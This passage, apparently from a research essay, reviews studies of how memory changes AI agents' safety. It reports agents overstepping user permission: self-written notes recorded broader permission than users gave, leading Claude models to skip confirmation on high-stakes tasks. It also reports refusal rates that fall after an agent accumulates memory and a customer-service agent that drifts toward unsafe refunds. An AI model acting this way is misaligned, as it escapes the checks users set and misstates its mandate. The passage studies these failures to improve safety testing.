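| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | +8.9 | +0.4 |

The extra instructions had little effect or made agents slightly safer, so a longer prompt does not explain the increase in unsafe behavior. But part of the increase may reflect greater competence instead of less caution. In 18–39% of the cases that went from safe to unsafe, depending on the model, the advice mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it complete a task it had previously failed. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents reject only 5–10% of SafeAgentBench's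 hazardous instructions. Some agents without memory may therefore have seemed safe because they could not complete the hazardous tasks.

The agents in this experiment received text descriptions of their surroundings, and their memories contained general advice rather than knowledge of one home. No published test appears to measure how an embodied agent's safety changes as it builds up memory of a single home.

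Some kinds of memory should make a robot safer. In *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent puts a saucepot on the stove, hiding a paper towel from its camera. An agent that forgets objects once they are out of view could start a fire, but this one remembers them and completes the task safely. Without this feature, its rate of safe completion fell to the level of an agent with no such memory. That benefit came from memory within a task, but a robot could also remember a hazard from an earlier task.

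Studies of agents that do not control robots have found larger effects. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent collect strategies from three rounds of programming tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful requests then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the rate only to 66.9%. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites this work when discussing agents that change themselves, but none of the memory experiments involved a robot.

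Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, testing the agent every 10 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe after granting an unreasonable refund and receiving a high rating. A safety test at round 50 would have missed the problem. Each check used only 10 queries, so the exact timing is uncertain, but the result is a good reason to repeat safety tests during deployment.

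*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in newer models. During minor coding chores, users told the agent to stop asking for confirmation, and the agent wrote itself a note. In later sessions, it was given simulated high-stakes everyday tasks that called for checking with the user first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without checking in 79% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 58%, compared with at most 2% without memory.

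Raw transcripts of the same sessions affected these two models less than their own notes did. Across the models tested, 93% of the notes recorded broader permission than the user had given. An agent's summary can omit the circumstances in which an instruction applied, as the home robot's notes omitted the illness. A safety test that supplies carefully written memories would miss this problem, so researchers also need to test agents with notes the agents wrote themselves.
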